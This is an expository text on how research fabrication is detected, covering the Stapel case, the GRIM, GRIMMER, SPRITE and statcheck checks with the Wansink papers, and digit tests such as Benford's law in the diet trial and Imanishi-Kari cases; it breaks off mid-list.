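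The two students decided to tell Marcel Zeelenberg, the head of the department and a close friend of Stapel's. One of them first described a hypothetical case of a professor who had committed fraud, presenting it as real, and asked what Zeelenberg thought. He answered that the professor should hang from the highest tree. The students then waited until late summer, when all three would be at a conference in London and Zeelenberg could not go straight to Stapel's office. They talked there until nearly three in the morning. Callaway counts three young researchers who reported Stapel, while Bhattacharjee describes these two students and the professor who had backed them.

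Back in Tilburg, Zeelenberg asked his friend Stapel why some figures were identical in different studies. Stapel promised to be more careful and denied faking anything. The rector, Philip Eijlander, then questioned Stapel for about five hours and was not convinced by his defence.

Stapel now had to say where his studies had taken place. He drove to Groningen, where he claimed to have run several of them, but could not remember which buildings had stood there at the time. A computer centre looked usable as a location. On the way home he stopped at Utrecht station, the supposed site of the litter study, and looked for a spot that fitted the row of six seats he had described in *Science*. He found none, gave up, and confessed to his wife. The university suspended him a week later. His years of practice at producing convincing numbers did not help him here, because anyone could visit the station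 and check his description.

### What the three committees found

Each of the universities where Stapel had worked set up a committee, led by Levelt at Tilburg, Ed Noort at Groningen and Pieter Drenth at Amsterdam. They published their joint final report, Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees' *Flawed science* (2012), in November 2012. In its foreword, reproduced in theartof12's *Whistleblowers in the Netherlands, Flawed science* (2013), the committees explain that they reviewed all his work because other researchers would otherwise keep building on false results. They examined the publications and any surviving data, interviewed collaborators and had statistical support. Stapel at first helped by identifying papers he had based on invented data, but he stopped, saying he was not physically or emotionally able to continue.

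Levelt and the other two chairs later wrote in a letter that, of 137 publications, the committees had judged 55 fraudulent and found serious evidence of fraud in another 10. (A University of Groningen news item, *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012), gives 11 for the second group and dates the earliest to 1996.) The committees also found invented data in 10 doctoral dissertations that Stapel had supervised, seven at Groningen and three at Tilburg, and concluded that none of the students or co-authors had known. By December 2015 the website Retraction Watch had counted 58 retractions, according to a Stanford University reading list.

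These totals do not measure how well statistical checks detect fabrication, because the committees also had a partial confession and the testimony of collaborators. They also do not show that the remaining 72 publications were sound. The chairs wrote that selective or careless research practices appeared in a majority of the papers Stapel had co-authored. The committee also found evidence that when he did carry out experiments, he manipulated the results.

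The invented data were not very sophisticated. Callaway reports that effects were large, that missing answers and outliers (values far from the rest) were rare, and that the data almost always supported the hypothesis. Real volunteers skip questions, misread instructions and give the same answer to every question, and Stapel seems to have left most of this out. A commenter on Andrew Gelman's blog who had read the committees' interim report also mentioned strange correlations and identical means in two supposedly different samples.

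Some anomalies were visible in the published papers. Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen (2016), in *The value of statistical tools to detect data fabrication*, suggest that automated screening could have flagged a table in a 2008 paper by Ruys and Stapel, in which 15 of 32 cells repeat another cell. For a rough estimate of how many repeats to expect by chance, suppose the cells came from groups of fifteen people in one population, who gave whole-number answers with an SD of about 1. Two such groups would share both mean and SD a little under 1 percent of the time. The 32 cells form 496 pairs, so about four pairs should match by chance, which would make up to eight cells look like duplicates. Fifteen is well above that, but the expected number would be higher if most people had chosen the lowest answers on the scale, and lower if the groups differed. The table gave readers good reason to ask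 for the data, but not enough to conclude that Stapel had invented them.

### Why reviewers missed the fraud

Seventy co-authors, many reviewers for leading journals and the examining committees of 18 doctoral students had handled Stapel's papers. According to the chairs of the investigating committees, none of them suspected fraud or noticed more than a tiny part of what was wrong. The investigating committees blamed this on a research culture that they called careless, selective and uncritical "from the bottom to the top".

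In interviews with the committees, researchers defended bad methods with the words "that is what I have learned in practice", as *Some statistical dirty laundry* quotes the report. If an experiment failed, they might repeat it with small changes and publish only the version that worked. They might also compare the experimental group with a control group from another experiment, or leave out the one condition of three that did not fit the hypothesis. The committees called such methods verification bias, meaning any use of research procedures that represses negative results. Verification bias also makes a fabricator harder to notice, because a researcher whose studies always confirm their hypotheses doesn't stand out in a field where most published studies do.

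Social psychologists objected strongly to what they took to be an attack on their whole field. In *The Levelt critique of social psychology is “sloppy science”*, Wolfgang Stroebe, a retired professor of social psychology at Utrecht, accused the committees of denying any intention to judge the discipline and then judging it a few pages later. He argued that reviewers miss fraud in every science. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had printed a family tree by the cardiologist John Darsee in which a 17-year-old father had children aged 8, 7, 5 and 4. Reviewers for *Science* had passed Schön's nearly identical graphs, but nobody had concluded from these cases that medicine or physics was sloppy.

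Stroebe gave three reasons why reviewers overlook such things. Fraud is rare, so they do not think of it. Each reviewer sees only one or two of a fabricator's papers. Fabricators usually predict effects that are highly plausible. He added that the committees, unlike the reviewers, already knew that much of the work was fraudulent when they began to read it.

The chairs accepted part of this. They wrote that a comparison would more than likely have shown that social psychology was not unique, but that their assignment did not include making one. They added that they had explicitly declined to generalise about the field and had only recommended that it examine its own review procedures.

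Stroebe seems right that the reviewers' failure is weak evidence of a problem particular to social psychology. His point about hindsight explains less of the whole case, because the students found the fraud before any investigation had reached a verdict. But they had the data files, which reviewers did not, and still needed more than a year to collect enough evidence to report Stapel. The interviews are better evidence of a problem in the research culture, but they mostly concern people who had worked with him.

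### How frauds come to light

Stroebe and two other social psychologists, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears, had already analysed 40 major fraud cases, few of them from psychology, in *Scientific misconduct and the myth of self-correction in science* (2012). Most had come to light through whistleblowers with inside information, and hardly any through peer review. They found that Stapel's case most resembled those of Schön, Darsee and three other young stars of physics and medicine, who had all published at a remarkable rate and reported data that were too good to be true.

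The 40 cases were a convenience sample, chosen because information about them was available. A random sample of all frauds is impossible because nobody has a list of the undetected ones. The tally can therefore show how known frauds were exposed, but not how likely a fabricator is to be exposed. To use made-up numbers, if colleagues had exposed 27 of the 40, that count would be the same whether ten or ten thousand other fabricators had escaped. Well-documented cases also tend to be large and to involve famous people, and Stapel's methods may have little in common with those of someone who invents one modest dataset and stops.

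The tally also reflects which methods people were using at the time. Few outsiders checked other researchers' data for fabrication before 2012, so few cases could have started that way. The Smeesters case did start with an outsider. The Psychologist reports that Uri Simonsohn of the University of Pennsylvania asked Dirk Smeesters for his raw data and then reported what he found to Smeesters' head of school. Of the eight main cases from Schön to Gino, Stapel's is the only one in which the first suspicions came from people working closely with the researcher. In the other seven, the first clues were in results the researcher had already reported. But these eight are a convenience sample too, and they are well known partly because of the clever checks that exposed them. They can't show that outside examiners now catch more fabricators than colleagues do.

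### What colleagues can see, and what it costs them to report it

Colleagues have two kinds of information that rarely reach a reader. They may get the data files, and they see how often a researcher's studies fail. The young professor at Tilburg told Bhattacharjee that he had never seen one of Stapel's studies fail, while about half of the studies by even the best researchers usually do. At that rate, if each study's outcome is independent of the others, an honest researcher would have ten successes in a row about once in a thousand tries:

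$$0.5^{10}\approx 0.001$$

A reader of journals can't make the same comparison, because journals publish few failures from anyone. Among the original psychology studies that the Open Science Collaboration set out to repeat, 97 percent had reported significant results. If that rate is typical of honest published work, ten published studies in a row would all report success about 74 percent of the time, so a perfect published record would be almost no evidence of fraud.

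People who had this information did not always act on it. Vingerhoets had good grounds for suspicion but decided not to report it, and the senior colleague whom the young professor consulted saw no obligation to do so. Stapel was a dean by then and had influence over careers. University of Groningen (2011) reports that its own committee blamed the late discovery on his manipulative style and his abuse of his position. The student who first noticed the anomalies was also questioning three experiments that Stapel had run for him. In October 2011 Levelt could rule out the use of invented data for only seven of 21 doctoral students. The other 14 had to wait for the final report to learn whether their dissertations were affected. Groningen did not revoke any degrees, but nobody could have promised the students that in advance.

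Scientific American's *Reluctance to act on suspicions about fellow scientists* adds that departments often side with a colleague against students, who have low status and will soon leave, and that some retaliate. The article gives no figures on how common this is. More than a year after Stapel's confession proved them right, the student and the professor still took the risk seriously enough to ask Bhattacharjee not to name them.

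Stapel could have removed many of the signs that gave him away by preparing better. He could have let half of his studies fail, added missing answers and outliers, and generated each row of data separately on a computer. After the interim report, several people on Andrew Gelman's blog proposed that psychologists should have to publish their data. One commenter replied that this would only have slowed Stapel down, since he would have spent a few more nights on his files. Another disagreed, arguing that Stapel's fabrications were clumsy enough for a trained reader to find. Both could be right, since a trained reader might have caught the files Stapel had made, but he might have made more convincing ones if he had expected strangers to read them.

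Stapel would have found it harder to prepare for questions about people and places. Every study at a school would have involved a head teacher, a class of children and paid assistants, and a suspicious student could have contacted any of them. Stapel kept his collaborators away from the schools by insisting that he alone deal with them. A fabricator who worked alone would not need to do this, but Stapel owed much of his output to the students who designed the studies and wrote the papers.

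## Arithmetic checks on published numbers: the GRIM test and its relatives

The students who exposed Stapel had his data files, but readers of a journal usually have only summary statistics. These have to agree with one another and with the number of people in the study. If they don't, a reader with a calculator can prove that something in the paper is wrong, but showing that somebody made up the numbers is much harder. In the best-known case, critics found about 150 inconsistencies in four papers from the laboratory of Brian Wansink, a food researcher at Cornell University, but saw no evidence of fabrication when they examined the data.

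### Why some means are impossible

If 28 people each answer a question with a whole number, the mean is a whole number divided by 28. It can therefore change only in steps of 1/28, or about 0.036, so most two-decimal numbers can't be the mean, even after rounding. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) turned this into a check on published papers. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", where granularity is the size of the steps.

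They illustrate it with a made-up study in which 28 students drink Kool-Aid, a soft drink, and then rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they believe that pigs can fly. The reported mean is 5.19. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, so the nearest possible totals are 145 and 146. But

$$\frac{145}{28}=5.179 \approx 5.18 \qquad \frac{146}{28}=5.214\approx 5.21$$

The mean of 28 whole-number answers cannot round to 5.19. The comparison group of 27 students has a reported mean of 3.87, which is also impossible, because 104/27 rounds to 3.85 and 105/27 to 3.89.

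A two-decimal mean can end in any of 100 pairs of digits, and 28 people can produce only 28 of them. A mean picked at random would therefore fail the test 72 percent of the time. For *N* people, with *N* below 100, the chance of failing is

$$1-\frac{N}{100}$$

With 75 people, the test has only a 25 percent chance of catching a mistyped mean. With 100 people, possible means are 0.01 apart, so every two-decimal mean passes and the test can't detect any errors. A large sample is less of an obstacle when a paper contains several errors. Brown and Heathers calculate that six mistyped means, each from 75 people, would all pass only 17.8 percent of the time. Rounding to fewer decimals weakens the test much more. The charity table discussed earlier gave means to one decimal for groups of 20. Possible means for groups of that size are 0.05 apart, so any one-decimal mean would pass.

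Many questionnaires average each person's answers to several questions. With three questions, each person's score is a multiple of one third, so the checker has to multiply the number of people by three before running the test. Brown and Heathers give the example of 21 people, three questions and a mean of 3.77. That makes 63 answers. Since 237/63 rounds to 3.76 and 238/63 rounds to 3.78, a mean of 3.77 is impossible. With 25 people and five questions there are 125 answers, and the test no longer works.

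A checker who treats a scale of several questions as a single question will flag honest results. *GRIM*, the guide to the scrutiny software package for such tests, has an example with six means from 40 people on a three-question scale. Three of the means fail if the checker makes this mistake, although all six are possible.

The test works on much larger samples when papers report percentages. A percentage with one decimal place is equivalent to a proportion with three, so the limit on sample size rises from 100 people to 1,000. In a sample of 847, for example, 29.1 percent is impossible, because 246 people are 29.0 percent and 247 are 29.2 percent.

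### How common impossible means are

Brown and Heathers searched three leading psychology journals for articles from 2011 to 2015 that mentioned Likert scales (ratings such as 1 to 7). They examined 260 articles but could test only 71, mainly because the others had no suitable whole-number data or had samples that were too large. Of the 71 articles, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained several.

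Brown and Heathers then asked for the data behind the 21 articles with the more serious problems. They received data, or enough information to check the numbers, for nine articles, and all nine contained real reporting errors. Several authors had given the wrong group size, for example by failing to subtract participants they had excluded or people who had skipped a question. One team had selected the wrong cells in a spreadsheet, so the calculation for one group included the mean and SD of the other group as if they were two more participants. Another author had copied the wrong numbers from the statistical software. Brown and Heathers had also made a mistake, because they missed that one measure averaged several questions. Two of the nine articles needed extensive corrections.

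All of these explanations are innocent, but they come only from authors who cooperated. Of the other twelve, five refused, two never replied, one had left academia and could not be reached, and four agreed to share their data but never did. A fabricator is more likely to be among these twelve than among the nine, but so is an honest researcher who has lost the files. The nine cases therefore show that ordinary mistakes often produce impossible means, but they can't be used to estimate how often fraud produces them.

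If about half of honest papers with testable data contain an impossible mean, finding one is weak evidence of fabrication. Suppose again that 2 percent of papers are fabricated, and suppose generously that every one of them fails the test. The probability that a failing paper is fabricated is then

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.98\times 0.5}\approx 0.04$$

This figure rises to about 8 percent if we count only the 16 of the 71 papers that had several impossible means. Both figures are too high if some fabricated papers pass the test. Crone later found that GRIM did not distinguish fraudulent papers from ordinary ones.

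### Checking SDs and p-values

*The GRIMMER test* (Anaya, 2016) extended the idea to standard deviations (SDs). GRIMMER first applies GRIM to the mean. It then checks whether whole-number answers from a sample of the reported size could produce the reported SD, and finally whether the mean and SD could occur together.

A small example shows why an SD can be impossible. Suppose that five people give whole-number answers with a reported mean of 3.2 and an SD of 0.67. Their answers must add up to 16. The published figures also determine the sum of the squared answers:

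$$(N-1)\,\text{SD}^2+N\,\text{mean}^2 = 4(0.67)^2+5(3.2)^2\approx 53$$

But this sum can't be 53. A whole number and its square are either both even or both odd, so if the answers have an even total, their squares do too. The nearest possible sums are 52 and 54, which give SDs of 0.45 and 0.84. An SD of 0.84 is possible with a mean of 3.2 but not with a mean of 3.0, which allows SDs of 0.71 and 1.00 and none between them. Anaya found such patterns by having a computer list the possible values for each sample size.

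GRIMMER works best with small samples and small SDs. When papers report SDs to two decimals, it adds nothing to GRIM for samples of 51 or more if the SD is above 2. But with a sample of 99 people and an SD below 1, it still rejects 56 percent of otherwise acceptable combinations.

The program statcheck searches an article for test results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association, such as "t(53) = 3.56, p < .001". The *t* value is the gap between two means divided by the typical size of its chance variation. The number in brackets is the degrees of freedom, which for two separate groups is the number of people minus two. Together these determine the p-value, so the program can recalculate it and flag a reported value that does not match.

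The example above, the result of the Kool-Aid study, passes statcheck even though both means are impossible. Van der Zee, Anaya and Brown (2017) explain in *Statistical heartburn* that statcheck does not check whether the *t* value or the degrees of freedom are correct. It also ignores tables and misses results in other formats.

### Rebuilding the data with SPRITE

SPRITE (sample parameter reconstruction via iterative techniques) finds datasets that could have produced a given set of summary statistics. In HackerNoon's *Introducing SPRITE and the case of the carthorse child*, Heathers starts with 20 people who all answer 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the mean is 3 and the SD is 0. Changing one answer to 4 and another to 2 leaves the mean at 3 but raises the SD to 0.32. A computer keeps making paired changes like this until the SD reaches the published value. It repeats the process hundreds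 of times to produce different datasets, and the user looks at what they have in common.

Heathers tried this on a 2012 paper by Wansink and his colleagues about whether attractive names make schoolchildren eat more vegetables. In one group, 45 children aged 8 to 11 received an average of 19.4 carrots, with an SD of 19.9. Since nobody can have fewer than zero carrots, an SD that large requires some very large servings. Heathers generated 500 datasets, looked at the largest serving in each, and concluded that at least one child must have had about 60 carrots.

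That conclusion is slightly too strong. The mean and SD would be the same if 22 children had no carrots, 20 had 40 each, and the other three had 36, 33 and 4. SPRITE finds only some of the possible datasets, so it can miss odd ones like this. But serving 40 carrots to each of 20 children is no more plausible than serving 60 to one child.

The table also contained a simpler error that Anaya had noticed. The carrots eaten and the carrots left over added up to 18.0 per child, but the table gave the total as 17.1. The journal corrected the paper in February 2018 and retracted it later that month.

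### The pizza papers

Wansink, who ran Cornell's Food and Brand Lab, drew attention to his own work with a blog post of advice for graduate students. The post mentioned several papers. Gelman (2017), in *Statistical heartburn*, a blog post about the critique of the same name, points out that four of them came from a single experiment that Wansink himself had called "flawed". Tim van der Zee, a doctoral student at Leiden University, read Wansink's post and looked up the papers. He told Mare (*Statistics reflux*) that he soon noticed the numbers did not add up. He then went through the papers with Anaya and Brown.

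The papers described diners at an Italian restaurant in New York State who paid either $4 or $8 for a lunch buffet. Some errors were visible without a calculator. The mean of ten whole numbers has at most one decimal place, but one table gave means of 2.25 and 3.92 for a group of ten. Two tables in the same paper should have described the same people, but their group sizes added up to 89 and 95.

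Other errors appeared only when the critics compared the papers. According to one paper, 12 diners who paid $8 had eaten exactly two slices of pizza. In another paper, the number was 21, although its sample of 95 seemed to be part of the first paper's sample of 122. In all, van der Zee and colleagues listed about 150 problems. They also ran statcheck on the four papers, and it found no errors, mainly because it could not read most of the test results.

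When the critics asked for the data, the lab's communications specialist suggested that they replicate the study instead. But repeating the experiment with new diners could not have shown whether 12 or 21 people ate two slices in the original. The lab released a dataset in April 2017, after the criticism had drawn press attention.

*Statistical infarction* (Anaya, 2017) reports that the critics knew of no other case with such a high density of impossible means and SDs, but that their inspection of the data suggested "no evidence of fabrication". They did find a worrying number of missing, unusual and logically impossible responses. These suggest poor research, but they also make fabrication somewhat less likely, since Stapel's invented files had few missing answers or outliers. The critics had earlier guessed that the lab had cut one project into four papers and mixed up the details. By this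 time they had found problems in at least 45 of the lab's publications.

Wansink's emails suggest that selective analysis was also a problem. The Scientist's *Emails reveal questionable practices by Cornell food scientist and his coauthors* quotes a message to the visiting graduate student who was analysing the buffet data. Wansink wrote that he didn't think he had ever done an interesting study in which the data "came out" the first time. Arithmetic checks can't detect selective analysis, because the published numbers may all be correct.

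A Cornell faculty committee found that Wansink had misreported data, used problematic statistical techniques and failed to document and preserve his research properly, as KPBS (2018) reports. In September 2018 the medical journal JAMA retracted six of his studies, and he announced his retirement within two days. Although the impossible numbers had started the scrutiny, JAMA retracted the studies because Cornell said that he had not kept the original data and that it could not vouch for the results.

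### What an impossible number proves

Readers need fewer assumptions to identify an impossible result than to judge an improbable one. If 28 people gave whole-number answers, a correctly rounded mean of 5.19 cannot occur, whatever the volunteers were like. A child with 60 carrots is only improbable, as are groups whose results are too similar. To judge an improbable result, readers need to know how honest data would usually look and how many other results could have been searched for oddities. They need neither to identify an impossible mean, but it proves only that the mean, the group size or the description of the data is wrong.

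A single wrong group size can make many correct means look impossible. Suppose that 26 people answered a set of questions and the author calculated every mean correctly, but the paper says that there were 28. Means for 26 people can have 26 different two-decimal endings, and 20 of these are impossible for 28 people. About three-quarters of the correct means could therefore fail the GRIM test, which is roughly the rate for numbers picked at random.

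Papers that give only the total number of participants leave even more room for error. The scrutiny guide discusses a study of 40 people in which the two groups had means of 4.71 and 5.3. With 20 people in each group, a mean of 4.71 is impossible, but Bauer and Francis showed that groups of 17 and 23 would make both means possible. Such a split would be unremarkable if people had dropped out or been assigned to groups at random.

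Typing errors are easier to identify, because they usually break the agreement between the means and the test result. Brown and Heathers give an example with two groups of 44 people, means of 5.36 and 4.77, and a *t* value of 2.31. If the author mistypes 5.36 as 5.63, the mean becomes impossible, and the published means imply a *t* value of 3.36, not the reported 2.31. This mismatch suggests that the software calculated the test correctly and the author miscopied the mean.

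Brown and Heathers are more suspicious when impossible means exactly reproduce the reported test result. Software calculates *t* from unrounded numbers, so recalculating it from rounded means often gives a slightly different answer. If the recalculated *t* matches exactly even though a mean is impossible, somebody may have made up the means and put them into an online calculator. This is better evidence of fabrication than an impossible mean alone, though a wrong group size or an overlooked multi-question scale could still explain some cases.

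In the Kool-Aid story, the fictional author created a significant result by adding 0.40 to one mean and subtracting 0.40 from the other. Brown and Heathers, who invented the test, give the honest means as 4.79 and 4.27. They overlooked that 4.27 is also impossible for 27 students, since 115/27 rounds to 4.26 and 116/27 to 4.30.

GRIM can also miss errors. Van der Zee and colleagues point out that if the true mean of 58 answers is 4.28, GRIM will catch a misprint of 4.27 but not one of 4.26, which is also a possible mean.

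GRIM is very good at catching fabricators who make up means directly and don't know about the test. With 28 people per group, ten means chosen at random would all pass only about three times in a million. Someone who knows about the test can check each mean with it before publishing, or claim more than 100 people per group.

Inventing the individual answers is an even simpler defence. Anyone who types 28 whole numbers into a spreadsheet and lets it calculate the mean and SD will get possible figures, because the arithmetic is the same whether or not the 28 people exist. Anaya acknowledges that GRIMMER can't detect this kind of fraud, but notes that inventing the data takes more work than inventing summary statistics. SPRITE has since removed most of that work, because it can produce a dataset with a chosen mean and SD in a few thousandths of a second. Stapel usually made up whole data files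 and didn't need such help. The means in his 2008 table with Ruys would pass GRIM, despite all the table's repeated cells.

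## Digit analysis: Benford's law and final digits

A fabricator who invents the individual answers will pass the arithmetic checks, but the digits may still look odd, because people who make up numbers tend to favour some digits and avoid others. Investigators can compare the first digits with a pattern called Benford's law, or check whether the final digits 0 to 9 occur about equally often. Tests of final digits have supported some findings of fabrication. But in the best-known case that relied on them, against the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari, an appeals board found the evidence unreliable and cleared her.

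### Benford's law

In many collections of numbers, the first digit is more often small than large. Benford's law gives the probability that a number begins with the digit *d*:

$$P(d)=\log_{10}\left(1+\frac{1}{d}\right)$$

About 30.1 percent of the numbers should begin with 1, but only 4.6 percent with 9.

A town that grows by a fixed percentage each year shows why. If it starts with 1,000 people, it has to double before its population stops beginning with 1. At 9,000, it needs to grow by only 11 percent to reach 10,000, where the first digit is 1 again. The population therefore begins with 1 for much longer than with 9. The same is true of any data that are spread fairly evenly over several powers of ten on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. On that scale, the stretch from 1 to 2 takes up 30.1 percent of the distance from 1 to 10, and the stretch from 9 to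 10 only 4.6 percent.

Most psychological measurements cover too narrow a range for Benford's law to apply. Ratings from 1 to 7 can't begin with 8 or 9. IQ scores have a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, so about half of them begin with 1 and almost none with 2, 3 or 4. Genuine data of either kind would fail a Benford test badly. In *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, Crone (2025) lists the conditions for using one: the scale needs a true zero, the values should run from about 1 to 100,000 with little rounding, and there should be at least 250 of them. Psychologists seldom have such data. Crone cites studies in medicine, accounting and biology in which Benford's law distinguished fraudulent papers from genuine ones. However, Hartgerink and colleagues found that digit analysis performed at chance on data that psychologists had fabricated for a study.

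### Final digits

The test on final digits needs measurements recorded more finely than anyone could repeat them, but the data don't have to span several powers of ten. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the US Public Health Service, has used the test in several investigations. ORI's *Check Rightmost Digits for Uniform Distribution* gives the example of a radioactive sample that might yield 5,179, 5,118 and 5,134 when counted three times. Chance alone makes a count of this size vary by about its square root, or roughly 70, so the last digit is about equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9.

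Many studies don't record numbers with a needlessly precise final digit. The behavioural science blog Data Colada points out that this is true of rating scales and of questions about how much people would pay. A volunteer who circles 5 on a seven-point scale has chosen that digit, so there is no reason to expect all the digits to appear equally often.

Suppose that a paper reports 200 weights to a hundredth of a gram, with these final digits:

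| Final digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 9 | 22 | 24 | 25 | 17 | 8 | 23 | 27 | 24 | 21 |

If all digits were equally likely, each should occur about 20 times. The chi-square statistic measures how far the counts are from this by squaring each gap, dividing by the expected count and adding up the results:

$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(\text{count}-20)^2}{20}=\frac{394}{20}=19.7$$

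The counts must add up to 200, so only nine can vary freely, which gives 9 degrees of freedom. Chance would produce a chi-square of at least 19.7 about 2 percent of the time.

That is too common to justify an accusation. A reader who tested 50 honest datasets would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one this uneven. If 2 percent of datasets are fabricated and half of those would produce a result this extreme, the probability that a flagged dataset is fabricated is

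$$\frac{0.02\times 0.5}{0.02\times 0.5+0.98\times 0.02}\approx 0.34$$

Two out of three flagged datasets would therefore be genuine. The digits 0 and 5 do look suspicious, because together they occur only 17 times instead of about 40. This shortage would be much stronger evidence against chance if someone had predicted it before looking at the data. A reader who notices it afterwards has to allow for all the other patterns that would have seemed just as odd.

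Honest data can also have uneven final digits for reasons other than chance. If a clinic measures adults in whole inches and converts the results to whole centimetres, nobody between 60 and 72 inches tall will have a recorded height ending in 1, 4, 6 or 9. With 200 patients, the chi-square statistic would be very large even though every measurement was real.

ORI describes two cases in which it could compare numbers that had supporting records with numbers from the same source that didn't. In one, a researcher's notebook contained radioactivity counts for spots that nobody had cut out of the experimental sheets, so no machine could have counted them. The final digits of these counts were significantly uneven, while those of counts with a machine's printed tapes were not. In the other, a published table had uneven final digits only in the one column without supporting notebook data. These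 comparisons are better evidence than a single uneven dataset, because the supported numbers show what the final digits of genuine data looked like in the same work. But ORI chose both cases to illustrate the method, so they don't show how often it fails.

### Experiments with invented digits

Mosimann, Wiseman and Edelman (1995), in *Data fabrication*, tested whether people can deliberately produce random digits. They asked volunteers to make up three-digit lottery numbers and collected 8,280 digits. Many volunteers could not produce an even distribution. They did best with the first digit, but doing well at one position did not predict doing well at another. The digits from most to least popular were 1, 2, 3, 6, 4, 9, 7, 0, 8 and 5. A shortage of 0s and 5s, as in the example, would fit this order, although fabricators may not all share these preferences.

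Mosimann and colleagues expected real fabricators to do worse than their volunteers. Someone who invents a measurement has to think about the first digits, which determine whether its size is believable, but may give the last ones no thought. They added that even a fabricator who knew about the test could not be sure of passing it. This applies only to digits made up by hand, since random digits generated by a computer would pass.

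Even without a computer, people can get better at imitating randomness with practice. In *Can People Behave "Randomly"?* (Neuringer, 1986), students typed sequences of two numbers. At first, all the sequences differed from random ones, but after feedback on five or ten statistical measures, the students learned to produce sequences that were indistinguishable from a computer's on those measures. It is less clear whether people who know Benford's law can make up numbers by hand that follow it, but a computer can do this for them. If it picks a random number *u* evenly between 0 and 5, the values of 10 to the power *u* will follow the law exactly.

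People who have never heard of Benford's law may also invent numbers whose first digits come close to it. Diekmann (2007), in *Not the First Digit! Using Benford's Law to Detect Fraudulent Scientific Data*, asked people to invent regression coefficients, which are estimates of how much one quantity changes with another. He also examined published coefficients, whose digits roughly followed Benford's law or at least became less frequent as they got larger. The first digits of the invented coefficients showed the same decline in frequency, perhaps because the volunteers had a sense of what such numbers usually look like. Their second, third and fourth digits fitted Benford's law less well. Diekmann concluded that investigators should pay more attention to later digits.

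Benford's law predicts much more even frequencies for these later digits. According to a table in *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford's Law*, second-digit probabilities fall only from 12.0 percent for 0 to 8.5 percent for 9. By the fourth digit, all ten probabilities are between 9.98 and 10.02 percent. A Benford test on fourth digits is therefore almost the same as a test for equal frequencies.

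Three years later, Diekmann and Jann (2010), in *Benford's Law and Fraud Detection*, doubted whether the law was an appropriate way to tell manipulated estimates from honest ones. They pointed out that a valid test needs low rates of both false positives and missed fabrications. Missed fabrications are especially likely when an author invents only some of the numbers. If one number in ten is invented, the digit frequencies shift by only a tenth as much as they would if all were. Chi-square depends on the squares of these shifts, so an investigator would need about 100 times as many numbers to detect the fabrication equally well.

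### The diet trial

In a clinical trial that randomly assigns patients to two groups, investigators can test final digits without assuming that each digit should be equally common. Nurses may round blood pressures to the nearest 5 or 10, but before treatment starts they should do so equally often in both groups. Al-Marzouki, Evans and colleagues (2005) used this idea in *Are these data real?* to examine a trial of a diet rich in fruit and vegetables, which reportedly included 831 patients with heart disease. Referees for the medical journal BMJ had become suspicious because the p-values did not match the means, standard deviations and group sizes. The journal asked for the data, and the trial's first author sent handwritten sheets.

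For comparison, Al-Marzouki and colleagues took 838 patients from a large trial of a blood pressure drug that nobody suspected. They looked only at measurements from the start of each trial, when the two groups should have differed only by chance. In the diet trial, they could test 21 of the 22 variables, because the author had not supplied the heights. The final digits differed significantly between the groups for 14 of them, when chance would produce about one. In the drug trial, the final digits did not differ significantly for any of the five available variables.

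Heights in the drug trial show why this comparison is better than a simple test for equal frequencies. Their final digits were extremely uneven, with a chi-square of about 240 in one group and 250 in the other, so they would have failed the simple test. But the pattern was almost the same in both groups, as it should be if the staff rounded everyone's height in the same way.

Al-Marzouki and colleagues wrote that digit preference by itself is not evidence of misconduct. Two people with different rounding habits might each have recorded one group. This should not have happened in the diet trial, because the people recording the data supposedly did not know which group a patient was in. Different rounding habits would also have had little effect on means and SDs, but the groups had significantly different means for 10 variables and significantly different variances (the squares of the SDs)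 for 16. For carotene, a pigment in vegetables, the p-value for the difference in means was about 2 × 10⁻¹³³.

Al-Marzouki and colleagues also considered whether someone had interfered with the random assignment of real patients. A doctor who wanted sicker patients in one group would have changed the means of related measurements consistently, but different measures of cholesterol showed completely different patterns. They concluded that the data were fabricated or falsified. The differences in means and variances seem stronger evidence of this than the digit tests, several of which gave results that were only just significant. The BMJ tried without success to have the case investigated. *Suspected research fraud* (White, 2005) explains that editors have nowhere to turn when a suspected researcher works outside the jurisdiction of official research bodies.

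Buyse, George and colleagues (1999), in *The Role of Biostatistics in the Prevention, Detection and Treatment of Fraud*, recommended a similar comparison between hospitals in the same trial. They argued that such techniques work because plausible data are hard to invent, especially when each patient has many related measurements. But a fabricator could evade a comparison of randomly assigned groups by inventing all 831 patients first and then having a computer divide them at random. However strange the digits were, they would differ between the groups only by chance.

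### The Imanishi-Kari case

In 1986 Imanishi-Kari, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a paper in the journal *Cell* with the Nobel laureate David Baltimore and four others. They reported that adding an antibody gene from another strain to mice also changed the antibodies made by the mice's own genes. Margot O'Toole, a postdoctoral researcher in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, could not reproduce some of the work, and then found 17 notebook pages that seemed to contradict the paper. Scientists at two universities and a panel for the National Institutes of Health examined her concerns. The panel found serious errors but no misconduct.

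The inquiry began to focus on possible fabrication after a congressional subcommittee asked the Secret Service, which investigates forged currency, to examine the notebooks. In October 1994 ORI concluded that Imanishi-Kari had deliberately fabricated and falsified data, and it joined in proposing a ten-year ban on federal research funding for her.

Part of the evidence concerned radioactivity counts that Imanishi-Kari had rounded and written down by hand. Bohossian (2006), in *A Case of Scientific Fraud?*, reconstructs the analysis by ORI's statistical expert, Mosimann. Mosimann took the last nonzero digit of each count unless it was also the first digit, so 38,200 gave a 2 and 800 was left out. He expected the digits 1 to 9 to occur equally often. They were significantly uneven in 15 of 16 sets of questioned counts, but in only one of 15 comparison sets, and that one result was no longer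 significant after he corrected for running 15 tests. Six of the 16 questioned sets were parts of two others, but the digits were uneven in all ten separate sets.

Imanishi-Kari appealed, and a three-member panel that included an independent scientist held a six-week hearing. On 21 June 1996 it ruled that ORI had not proved any of its charges by a preponderance of the evidence. Bohossian gives four objections that the board made to the digit analysis:

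- Imanishi-Kari might have preferred certain digits when carelessly writing down real counts.
- Equal frequencies are a reasonable assumption for the rightmost digits, but Mosimann had not used those.
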